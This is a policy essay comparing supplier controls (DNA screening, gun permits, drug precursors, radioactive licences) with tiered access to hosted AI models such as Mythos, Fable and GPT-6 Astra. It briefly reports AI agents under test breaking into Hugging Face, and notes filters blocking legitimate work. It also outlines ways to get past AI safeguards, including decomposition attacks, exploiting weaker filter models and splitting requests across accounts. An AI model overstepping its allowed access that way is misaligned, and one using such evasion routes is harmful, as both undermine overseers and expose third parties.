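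That last aim conflicts with buyer duties. Mara has to know which suppliers are certified before she can obey the rule, but a public list would also show Karl which companies are missing from it. California's public declarations raise the same problem, though a company that sells without one there is breaking the law. Officials can keep individual test results secret, but hiding which companies take part is much harder.

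### When the seller supplies a machine

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. Researchers can get a sequence without waiting for a delivery, but there is no outside company to check the order. If a manufacturer checks the buyer only when it sells the machine, that one check has to cover everything the machine later makes. An honest laboratory may also employ a dishonest technician or resell the machine.

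A control can instead apply each time someone uses a benchtop DNA synthesis machine. The 2024 framework covered sales of these machines. According to NTI, the new policy goes further by requiring them to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised. It permits limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. In effect, the manufacturer takes on a duty like a DNA seller's, even though the laboratory makes the DNA.

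This depends on the machine having the control and on users being unable to remove it. According to Wang, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University warns that the policy does not cover the many machines already in use. It encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to buy these back or exchange them. Private buyers can also choose a new machine from a manufacturer outside the scheme, unless a law such as California's applies.

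The federal legislation may leave a wider gap. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the bill it examines governs the sale of a benchtop machine but not what the owner later makes with it. Monrad and colleagues think their plan requires securing these machines, but as far as they can tell, nobody works on the problem full-time.

### Objections on cost, delay and evasion

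Screening becomes more expensive relative to DNA as DNA gets cheaper, as Gronvall pointed out in an interview with KBIA, a Missouri radio station. Software can do most of the work, but a well-paid employee has to review doubtful matches. If one order in 100 needs an hour of review at $80, the average cost is 80 cents an order. That is 0.08% of the price of a $1,000 gene, but 1.6% of the price of a $50 gene.

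Gronvall proposed requiring federally funded scientists to buy from companies that screen, so that screening would become a commercial advantage. The new policy adopts this approach. Gammack prefers a uniform duty on sellers because a company that skips screening can still win orders from other customers, even if federally funded scientists must buy elsewhere. Both proposals would spread the cost of screening evenly rather than drop the checks. Esvelt expects the new policy to also create a great deal of work for biosafety staff at universities and other research institutions.

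Delay mainly affects people like Mara, who order sequences from dangerous organisms for good reasons. A student ordering a common laboratory gene should notice no delay. Sellers can reduce the burden by keeping a verified customer's details on file, although they still have to consider each new sequence. Monrad and colleagues include cheap and easy access for legitimate customers among their targets for 2030, alongside coverage and accuracy. Without a target for access, a company could look careful simply by refusing more orders.

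Some critics accept screening but oppose putting it into law. *Double-Edged DNA*, an older essay in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that voluntary guidelines work better because regulations are slow to write and hard to change as technology advances. California's fixed version of the 2024 framework is a fair example of this problem. The federal policy lets NIST maintain the list and the tests, and calls for a review at least every four years. NTI wants Congress to have binding rules reviewed every two years. Voluntary guidelines are easier to update, but sellers can ignore them.

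The most serious objection is evasion. Esvelt fears that an attacker could split an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees enough to recognise the danger. Monrad and colleagues agree that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because there are new ways of assembling DNA. Sellers could screen shorter pieces, but their staff would then have more chance matches to review. They could also compare orders across companies, although customers may not want them to share confidential designs. The Effective Altruism Forum post complains that under the federal bill a system for detecting split orders "may" be maintained but does not have to be.

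People can also obtain a dangerous pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA. Gronvall points out that scientists can alter existing DNA by many other methods, and she wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks. Monrad and colleagues are starting work on other suppliers, including contract research companies, automated laboratories and sellers of live pathogens. A buyer refused by DNA companies might turn to any of these suppliers, so reports of refused orders would be more useful if they went to them as well as to the police.

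## What firearms, drug precursors and radioactive sources show

Attacks with pathogens are too rare for anyone to judge DNA screening by counting the attacks it has prevented. Guns and illegal drugs provide better evidence because people misuse them so often that researchers can compare deaths or hospital admissions before and after a rule changed. For radioactive materials, the evidence comes from government investigators who have posed as buyers to test the licensing system.

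### Seller checks and buyers' permits for guns

Federal law in the United States requires licensed gun dealers to run a background check on each customer, which is a provision control. The dealer sends the customer's details to the FBI and normally has an answer within minutes. The sale can go ahead if no answer has come after three business days, according to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*. Federal law does not require private sellers to run a check. *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies* (Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues, 2026) reports that surveys suggest 28% to 43% of guns come from someone other than a licensed dealer.

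Some states have responded by extending the check to private sales. Others require buyers to get a permit before they approach any seller, usually by applying in person to a law enforcement agency. The permit is an acquisition control, like Britain's acid licence.

Connecticut began requiring a permit for handguns in 1995. Kara Rudolph and colleagues (2015) estimated the effect with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other states whose gun homicide rate had followed Connecticut's before the law. The estimated effect is the difference between Connecticut's rate and the blend's after the law. Using data from 39 states from 1984 to 2005, they found that the law reduced gun homicides by 40%. A simpler comparison with other states showed a smaller reduction, according to the review *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*.

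The main weakness is that the result comes from comparing one state with a blend that was mostly Rhode Island. If Rhode Island had an unusually violent few years, Connecticut's law would look more effective than it was. The law also raised the minimum age for buying a handgun and required safety training, so the permit requirement may not explain the whole effect.

Missouri made the opposite change in 2007, when it repealed a law that required handgun buyers to get a permit from the local sheriff. Daniel Webster and colleagues (2014) compared Missouri with other states and found that the repeal raised the state's gun homicide rate by 23% up to 2010, with no similar change in other homicides. However, Missouri also widened the right to use deadly force in self-defence in 2007. The researchers adjusted for other changes in the law, but the effects of two changes made in one state at the same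 time are hard to separate.

In 2020 McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues re-estimated both effects with data up to 2017 in *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide*. The estimated reduction in Connecticut shrank to 28%, while the estimated increase in Missouri grew to 47%. They also examined Maryland and Pennsylvania, which had extended seller checks without requiring a permit, and found no consistent effect on gun deaths. Homicides without a gun also rose in Missouri, by 18%, which the end of a gun permit can't easily explain, so some of the state's rise in gun homicides probably had other causes.

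The best-known test of wider seller checks began in 1991, when California extended them to private sales and barred people convicted of violent misdemeanours from buying guns. Alvaro Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues (2019) compared California with a synthetic control and found no net change in gun homicides over the next ten years. Because both measures began together, the study cannot separate their effects. It also does not show whether the checks were ineffective or too few private sellers carried them out.

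Studies of many states depend less on any one state's history. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) compared changes within each of 48 states with changes elsewhere from 1976 to 2022. States that required a permit for every gun had 18.3% fewer gun homicides than the model predicted without that requirement. For states that had only wider seller checks, the estimate was a 3.7% increase, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Permits made no clear difference to homicides committed without a gun, as one would expect if they worked by restricting guns.

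These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 32% reduction to a 1.9% reduction for permits, and from a 5.3% reduction to a 13.6% increase for seller checks. The two ranges overlap slightly, so the evidence that permits work better than seller checks is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. Siegel also warns that states may adopt permits because their gun homicide rates are already low or falling, and does not claim to have shown cause and effect.

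An earlier study of urban counties, which Siegel summarises, found 11% fewer gun homicides under permit laws and 10% more under laws that required more sellers to check buyers. It seems unlikely that checking more buyers would cause more murders. More likely, some states extended their checks when violence was getting worse, and the same kind of bias could affect the permit estimates.

Charbonneau and colleagues tried to get a clearer answer by studying gun robberies and assaults, which are more common than gun homicides. They used synthetic controls to estimate the effect of extending seller checks in five states that did so between 2013 and 2018. The average estimated changes were close to zero, at 0.5 more robberies and 0.4 more assaults per 100,000 people. But the robbery estimate could be wrong by nearly 10 per 100,000 in either direction. The average robbery rate was roughly 30 per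 100,000, so the study cannot rule out a reduction of almost a third. The crime records were also poor, and one state was missing more than 60% of its data on gun assaults.

### Why permits might do more than seller checks

A seller check can fail because the seller doesn't carry it out. After Colorado and Washington extended their checks, the number of checks changed little, which suggests that many private sellers carried on as before. In a 2019 survey cited by Charbonneau and colleagues, 22% of gun owners in states that required checks on private sales had got their latest gun without one. Other people avoid the check by stealing a gun or by having a "straw purchaser", someone with a clean record, buy one for them.

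Permits move the decision from the seller to an official with more information. Siegel suggests that having to appear before a law enforcement agency may matter, and that permit checks search state records that a federal check can miss, including some restraining orders and stalking convictions. Permits also make an honest private seller's job easier, because the seller can ask for a document instead of arranging a background check. Permits don't stop theft, and a straw purchaser with a clean record can get one.

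The research organisation RAND has reviewed this evidence for a decade. The fifth edition of its review covers 207 studies and reports increased confidence that permits may reduce gun homicides and total homicides (RAND, 2026). However, RAND still rates the evidence for permits as only "limited", according to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026). RAND finds "moderate" evidence that background checks by licensed dealers reduce gun homicides, and that extending checks to private sales reduces total homicides.

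The ratings are consistent with the studies in which permits did better, because they describe how many sound studies agree, not how large the effect is. Few states have adopted or repealed a permit law, so even a large effect would be hard to confirm. The evidence on guns therefore favours permits combined with seller checks over wider seller checks alone, but doesn't establish how much difference the permit makes.

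### Two chemical suppliers and the methamphetamine market

Methamphetamine producers need an ingredient such as ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also used in ordinary medicines. In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two suppliers that may have provided more than half of the ingredients used to make the drug nationwide. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia studied the effects in *The War on Drugs* (2009).

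Dobkin and Nicosia compared the market just before and after the action, using the agency's records of drug purchases and seizures along with hospital, treatment and arrest data from California. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved, and admissions for drug treatment fell by 35%. Because these measures changed sharply together, the action is a more convincing cause than any gun law in the state comparisons. But they found no evidence of a substantial reduction in property or violent crime.

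The price returned to its earlier level within four months. Purity and hospital admissions took longer, but both were close to their earlier levels within 18 months. The study's main weakness is that it covers a single event, so it cannot show how long the next disruption would last or separate the effects of losing each supplier.

The recovery shows that other routes to the ingredients existed, or that producers could create them within months. One was the pseudoephedrine in cold medicines, which Congress put under tighter control in 1996. In this market, the share of blocked buyers who succeeded elsewhere grew as producers found new suppliers and changed their methods, whereas the earlier calculation of alternative routes used a fixed share.

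The action still helped, because many people stayed out of hospital while the supply was short. Closing two companies also differs from putting a lasting duty on every supplier. The government removed the largest sources, but demand continued and the other sellers had more reason to meet it.

Later rules applied to every shop. From 2004, states and then Congress put pseudoephedrine behind the counter, limited how much each customer could buy, and required identification and a record of the sale. In a second study, Dobkin, Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg (2014) found that the state restrictions cut the number of small domestic laboratories by about a third, but they found no evidence that people used less methamphetamine. The rules probably reduced fires and poisonings in home laboratories, but they made cold medicine slightly harder for everyone to buy and left the main supply of methamphetamine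 in place, because large producers in Mexico did not need to buy cold medicine at American pharmacies.

### A licence that the seller does not verify

Hospitals, builders and oil companies use sealed radioactive sources to treat cancer, test soil and inspect pipes. Someone could also put one in a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. American buyers therefore need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that has taken over its licensing role. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested this system with invented companies.

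In the test the GAO reported in 2007, the NRC gave one of these companies a genuine licence within weeks, without visiting it. The investigators altered the licence to remove its limit on quantity, and suppliers agreed to sell them far more than the NRC had approved. The investigators had also applied to a state regulator, but withdrew that application when the state said it would inspect the site. In a simpler test the GAO reported in 2022, investigators forged licences, and two suppliers accepted them and shipped radioactive material. The investigators refused the deliveries so that the material would be returned safely.

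The 2007 and 2022 tests exposed different failures. In 2007 the licensing office approved a company that didn't exist, which a site visit might have prevented. In a test reported in 2016, two of the three licensing authorities that the GAO approached turned its invented company down. The 2022 test bypassed the licensing office altogether, so stricter examination of applicants would have made no difference, because even a refused applicant could have forged a licence.

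Sellers often see only the copy of a licence that the buyer provides, which may be forged. If a seller asks the issuer, which holds the original record, whether the licence is real and what it allows, the seller no longer has to rely on evidence the buyer controls. This also catches a licence that has expired, been revoked or been altered since it was issued. Checking the licence against photo identification, as British acid sellers must, works well against someone using a borrowed licence but much less well against someone who has forged one in his own name.

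American rules require suppliers to verify licences with the issuer, or through an online system, before they transfer the most dangerous quantities. The suppliers in the 2022 test were selling smaller amounts, for which a copy of the licence was enough. The GAO asked the NRC to require verification for those sales immediately and to make licences harder to forge. The NRC agreed with both recommendations, but chose to require verification through a new regulation. That regulation had not taken effect by the end of 2024, 17 years after the GAO reported that suppliers had agreed to sell to a buyer with an altered licence.

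The tests involved only a handful of purchases, so they cannot show what share of suppliers would accept a forgery, and professional investigators may be better at deception than most criminals. The tests do show that the route worked, which nobody could have learned by waiting for a dirty bomb attack.

### Licences and suspicious-transaction reports in Europe

The European Union's Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, combines buyer licences with duties on sellers of explosives precursors. Members of the public may not buy or possess restricted chemicals above set concentrations. A country can license exceptions up to a second, higher limit, and sellers must check the licence. Professional buyers do not need a licence, but the seller must ask about their identity, their business and the intended use. Sellers must report suspicious transactions, including attempted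 ones, within 24 hours, and online marketplaces must also detect and report them.

These reports can flag a buyer who has a valid licence but behaves strangely, which a licence check alone would not. They can also help identify a buyer who tries one shop after another, provided someone puts the reports together. With licensing, sellers do not have to judge every member of the public by instinct.

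The 2013 rules let countries allow members of the public to buy some of the chemicals without a licence, as long as the seller registered the sale. The 2019 regulation that replaced them ended that option. A register can help police trace a bomb-maker, but it may not stop him from buying the chemicals.

There is little evidence of how well these controls work. The regulation required the European Commission to evaluate it by February 2026. Before proposing it, the Commission reviewed the 2013 rules and concluded that they had reduced the amount of these chemicals on the market and increased the reporting of suspicious transactions. These findings do not measure how many attacks the rules prevented. Reports may have increased because sellers became more alert, because more plotters tried to buy, or because sellers reported harmless customers to protect themselves. The police would have to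 publish the outcomes of the reports to distinguish these explanations, which could help plotters learn which behaviour gives them away.

### What carries over to rare catastrophic misuse

The ways these controls fail generalize better to other dangerous capabilities than the measured effect sizes do. A forged permit works on any supplier who doesn't contact the issuer, whether the product is radioactive material or a vial of plague. Larry Wayne Harris exploited a similar weakness when he ordered plague. The select agent program has since largely closed that gap for listed pathogens by requiring approval of each transfer. Another widely applicable lesson, from the gun studies, is that a legal duty to check every buyer has little effect if many sellers ignore it.

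The 18% or 28% reductions for gun permits do not apply to permits for select agents. These figures are averages across thousands of offenders, including people who would use a gun in a quarrel if they had one to hand. Someone planning a mass killing may be willing to spend months looking for another supplier. Americans also already own hundreds of millions of guns, so people without a permit to buy one can still steal or borrow one. Select agents have few registered holders, which may make a permit for them more effective, but a single failure could do far more damage.

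Methamphetamine is an imperfect guide to how fast substitutes appear. Its producers had millions of customers and a strong profit motive, and many people were trying to replace the lost suppliers at the same time. A lone attacker has no such market and might never find another source, though he may need to find one only once. Eighteen months of disruption would be more useful against a pathogen if governments used the time to prepare a vaccine, whereas in a drug market the same users return.

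Mass shootings are the closest of these harms to a catastrophe, but they are hard to study. The Trace (2024) reported that RAND had found limited evidence that permit requirements may reduce them, after its earlier reviews had reached no conclusion. According to RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies*, the small number of states and the rarity of mass shootings make effects harder to detect.

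The problem is much worse for pathogens. Suppose, for illustration, that a country would suffer one catastrophic attack every ten years on average, and that a new control halves the rate. The chance of seeing no attack in the next 20 years is then:

Without the control: e^(−0.10 × 20) ≈ 14%

With the control: e^(−0.05 × 20) ≈ 37%

Twenty years without an incident would therefore be less than three times as likely with a control that worked as with one that did nothing, so two decades of waiting would provide only weak evidence that the control works. Gun homicides are far more frequent, with almost 21,000 in the United States in 2021 alone, yet researchers still disagree about what background checks achieve.

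Covert tests avoid this problem because they measure the control instead of the harm. An agency can send 100 invented buyers to suppliers in a year, count how many get through, and repeat the exercise after a rule changes. The tests of DNA sellers with fragments of the 1918 influenza virus worked this way, and the new federal policy gives NIST a similar task. Covert tests don't show whether a refused attacker would give up or find another route. To find out, investigators would also have to try the other routes, including suppliers the rule doesn't cover.

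## Hosted AI models: how developers decide who gets which capability

The developer of a hosted AI model has a chance to catch a false buyer with every request, whereas the suppliers in the covert tests lost control once the goods left. In 2026 the two best-known developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, used this continuing control to sell their strongest models to the public while keeping some capabilities, mainly in cybersecurity, for customers they had vetted.

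### From an account to an answer

Suppose Nadia works for a penetration testing firm, which hospitals pay to break into their networks. She has found a flaw in a hospital's booking system and wants a model to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to get in, so that she can show the hospital how serious the flaw is. Karl, the would-be attacker from the earlier examples, wants the same exploit to shut the hospital down.

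Both need an account. For an ordinary account, the developer may know little more about them than an email address and a payment card. Nadia's firm can also apply for a verified tier by showing who it is and what work it does. If the developer approves, it relaxes some safeguards for the firm's account, so it has decided which capabilities Nadia can use before she sends a request.

OpenAI then applies several layers of safeguards to the request. It trains its models to refuse some requests and runs separate programs, called classifiers, that look for signs of abuse. Some classifiers examine the model's internal activity as well as the text. OpenAI also searches for abuse afterwards and acts against the people responsible.

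When a classifier flags a user's request, the developer can block it, pass it to a weaker model, or answer it and keep a record for review. If the user keeps rewording the request, the developer can suspend the account.

A developer can also impose new conditions on customers it has already approved and withdraw access if they don't comply, which a culture collection cannot do with a vial it has already shipped. OpenAI told individual members of its cybersecurity programme to get a physical security key by 1 October 2026 or lose their access. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an organisation that exceeds the limit on how many people can have its most sensitive access loses that access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

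### Glasswing, Mythos and Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

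Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It chose organisations whose software many people depend on, so that one repair would protect everyone who uses it.

In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare, to join Project Glasswing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had by then found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. This is good evidence that early access helps defenders find flaws, although the count is Anthropic's own and a flaw remains dangerous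 until someone fixes it.

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. According to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*, Claude Fable 5 went to the public with its safeguards in place, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a limited set of defenders with key safeguards removed. Fable 5 passes risky requests about cybersecurity or biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An honest user therefore gets a weaker answer instead of none, but a malicious user may also get an answer, so the arrangement is only as safe as the older model.

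The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share one model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The safeguards had little effect on that test score, but they would probably hinder a virologist or a penetration tester much more.

In October Anthropic opened a three-tier programme that security teams can apply to join, and moved Glasswing's members to the highest tier. Nadia's firm would want the middle tier, Red Team Access. If the firm is small and has no formal accreditation, it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A larger firm can qualify if it has recently been publicly credited with discovering a flaw.

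### Daybreak and the limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI opened its tools to more people earlier. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the company added tiers to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, giving users more powerful capabilities if they passed stronger verification. The highest tier received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into Blue, for defensive work, and Red, for authorised attacks.

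After a company is approved, an administrator still has to enable the relaxed safeguards for particular staff or projects, and some products also require the user to turn them on for a request. Much of the company's ordinary traffic can therefore stay under the standard safeguards.

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September tested this system. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. The public could use it for work such as secure code review, but OpenAI blocked exploit creation, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

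In mid-November, OpenAI still let only Red customers use Astra with reduced refusals. By the end of the month, it also let Blue users do so if their organisation had Red approval. OpenAI could widen access, or narrow it again, without shipping or recalling anything.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main evidence | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business check; description of the work; account security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real |
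| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of testing work; stricter security, including staff background checks | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems; why the Red Team tier is not enough | Attack testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Identity check and hardware key for individuals; organisations may have to describe their capabilities and planned work | Fewer refusals on several general models for defensive work |
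| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls | Penetration testing, exploit development, specialist cyber models |

Both companies monitor approved users. Anthropic requires data retention, with exemptions for some organisations, and keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default. Its programme also normally requires people to review what the automated system flags. Daybreak approval does not exempt a customer from OpenAI's data retention or usage policies.

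### Verified users for dual-use answers

These schemes resemble the proposal in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025). Its premise is that a filter checks only text, while the danger often depends on who is asking and why. For example, a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise could come from Mara, the vaccine researcher, or from someone trying to make a virus that escapes those antibodies.

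Under Wybitul's scheme, experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories and assign a form of verification to each. Basic biology stays open, laboratory protocols for gene editing might need an identity check, and the surface-protein question might need a biosafety certificate. A classifier identifies the category of the model's answer, and the system checks whether the user has the matching credential. If the user doesn't, the system can refuse and show which verification is required, or it can allow the answer with extra logging and review if the classifier is unsure.

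Limiting sensitive answers to verified users is also meant to stop decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts. A filter may pass every part, but an unverified user could not get answers to the sensitive ones.

Wybitul argues that offering verification only where the model now refuses everyone is a clear improvement, because honest users gain an option and lose nothing. This would be more convenient for honest users, but it would reduce safety unless very few malicious people pass the check, since the model now refuses them too.

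Requiring verification for answers that anyone can now get would burden honest users. Wybitul estimates that even requiring it for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But those queries come disproportionately from people like Mara, so an average over all users understates the burden on her field. Nobody had tested the scheme as a whole when Wybitul proposed it.

### Giving defenders a head start

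Differential access is a proposal for cybersecurity in which developers decide which defenders should get a capability as well as which attackers should not. Developers assess how dangerous the model is, then judge defenders by how securely they could use it and how many other people depend on them. They promote wide access to low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous to all but a select few.

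The argument against withholding a tool from everyone is that attackers may eventually steal, build or download a model with similar capabilities, and defenders would then be unprepared. Glasswing began close to denial by default, and Anthropic's October tiers moved towards managed access.

A small hospital may need help badly but be unable to keep a powerful tool secure. One answer is to give the tool to a specialist who works on the hospital's behalf. Anthropic can approve a firm like Nadia's to offer this service, provided that the firm's own staff operate the model and the hospital receives only reviewed results.

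### A capability that the developer can remove

Refusals and filters leave the dangerous capability inside the model, where a clever prompt may still reach it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a way to put such capabilities in removable parts. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module for each sensitive domain to the layers of a neural network. With four domains, a layer's output is:

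core + (a × virology) + (b × cybersecurity) + (c × nuclear physics) + (d × specialised code)

Each letter is 1 if the developer switches that module on and 0 if not. Mara's account could have the virology module on and the other three off. With four modules, the developer can set up a single model in 16 ways.

Training creates the separation. On virology papers, it always updates the virology module but updates the shared core only about half the time. On general text, it updates the core and occasionally switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without it.

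The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The researchers compared GRAM with data filtering, which trains a separate model for each set of permitted domains and leaves out data on the others. GRAM was about as good at keeping permitted knowledge and excluding the rest, and it needed one training run instead of five. When the researchers retrained the models on a small sample of the excluded material, GRAM resisted recovery of that knowledge about as well as filtering did, while a method that tries to erase knowledge after training lost most of its effect.

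GRAM did better than filtering when only half the training data had labels. The researchers scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict a domain's text equally well. On excluded domains, where lower is better, GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering 0.85. Much of what helps a small model predict a virology paper is general English, so a score of 0.60 does not mean that 60% of the dangerous knowledge remained.

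In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between permitted and excluded domains widened with size. That is encouraging, but Roland and colleagues ran the two largest sizes only once, did not test frontier models, and measured text prediction instead of success at dangerous tasks. They also did not test the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

Cybersecurity may be the hardest domain to remove. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, which nearly every customer wants. A module trained on cybersecurity papers would not contain all of that skill. GRAM also would not help if the developer switched the module on for the wrong person.

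### Impostors, insiders and stolen accounts

Karl could apply under a false name. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical identity document and may ask for a live selfie, which makes this harder. He could still pay someone with a clean record to apply for him, like the straw purchasers who buy guns for others.

For its higher tiers, Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a screenshot usually isn't enough. This avoids the mistake of the radioactive-material suppliers who trusted a copy of a licence. But organisations attest to their own security controls, including background checks on staff, and a careless firm may claim controls it doesn't apply.

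A dishonest employee of an honest firm passes all these checks, so the developer has to rely on monitoring to catch him. Someone who steals an approved account also gets its permissions. Hardware keys make accounts harder to steal, and Anthropic's temporary rule that access keys expire within seven days limits how long a stolen access key works. OpenAI by default accepts programmatic requests to GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted model, only from approved internet addresses, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

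An attacker can also spread requests over many accounts so that none looks suspicious, much as a buyer might split a DNA order among sellers. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use and found that 15 already had a commercial technical basis. That readiness holds only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability, which excludes a well-resourced intelligence service.

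### Filters that stop the wrong people

Nadia's and Karl's requests may be identical, because the code does not show whether the hospital consented. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards block some permitted work, even for approved users.

Fable 5's safeguards sent requests to the older model in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*. Because misuse is rare, most of those sessions probably belonged to legitimate users. Most of these users lose little by getting a weaker answer, so diversion suits a filter with many false alarms better than suspension does.

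Filters also miss some harmful requests. Wybitul notes that developers sometimes use a less capable model as the filter to avoid slowing down answers, and that attackers can exploit the gap in capability between the two models. A developer can rely less on judging requests by restricting what a product produces. In security audits with Mythos 5, users receive a patch or a description of the flaw, and the model rejects requests to carry out an attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. Karl could still learn from the description of an unpatched flaw.

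### Unequal access

Large companies can more easily produce evidence that reassures a developer. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access needs proof of a security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a bug bounty programme that has run for a year. Individuals cannot apply for that tier or for Daybreak Red, however skilled they are.

An applicant's location also matters. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company considers the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but a capable defender may be unable to change where it works.

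TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* reports that OpenAI has committed $1 billion to a programme that prioritises defenders with few resources, including local governments and community banks. Training and technical assistance may matter as much as free use of the model, because a town with no security staff has nobody to act on the flaws it finds.

### What the developer can read

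Monitoring requires a person or program to examine what customers type. Nadia's requests may describe unfixed security flaws in a hospital's network, so stored requests like hers would be valuable to a thief. Linking requests to verified identities also makes surveillance easier.

Willing (2026) reported in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* that OpenAI has previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for risky activity without retaining prompts or answers or letting OpenAI staff read them. Anthropic plans to run automated checks on data stored in the customer's own systems. Both approaches protect confidentiality, but they probably make it harder for a person to examine a doubtful case, and they may leave the developer with less evidence if police later ask for it.

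### Companies as licensing offices

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders can use the best tools. A security firm that loses access may lose business to a rival that keeps it. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. One of OpenAI's criteria is how far an applicant could strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which two reviewers could easily judge differently.

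Developers have some claim to decide who gets which capability, because they know their models better than any official does and can change a rule within days. But their interests conflict, since each approval brings revenue and each public misuse brings scandal. Both motives would be weaker in a government licensing office, and applicants could normally challenge its decisions in court.

The US government already takes part in decisions about the highest level of access. Anthropic reviews every new application for Specialized Access with US officials, and a federal export directive interrupted access to Mythos 5 in June 2026. But for most applicants, the company that sells the model also decides whether they are fit to use it.

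### When the developer is the user

All these checks apply only when a developer supplies a model to someone else. They do not cover use by the developer's own staff or automated agents, which involves no provision, just as duties on acid sellers do not cover someone who makes acid at home.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Stricter identity checks on customers would not have prevented the break-in, because no customer was involved.

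Preventing a repeat depends on how the developer isolates its tests, what it monitors, and who can stop a run. A rule could require these precautions of anyone who holds a sufficiently capable model, even if they have never offered it to customers, much as a possession rule for pathogens applies before any sale.

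## Government rules on who may be given access to an AI model

Until June 2026, AI companies mostly decided for themselves who could use their hosted models. That month, the US government told Anthropic it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government withdrew the requirement within three weeks, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

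### From voluntary review to worldwide shutdown

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of the most capable new models. According to S&P Global (2026), a developer could give the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the review covered, using tests that might be classified. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq.

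A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted defenders. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

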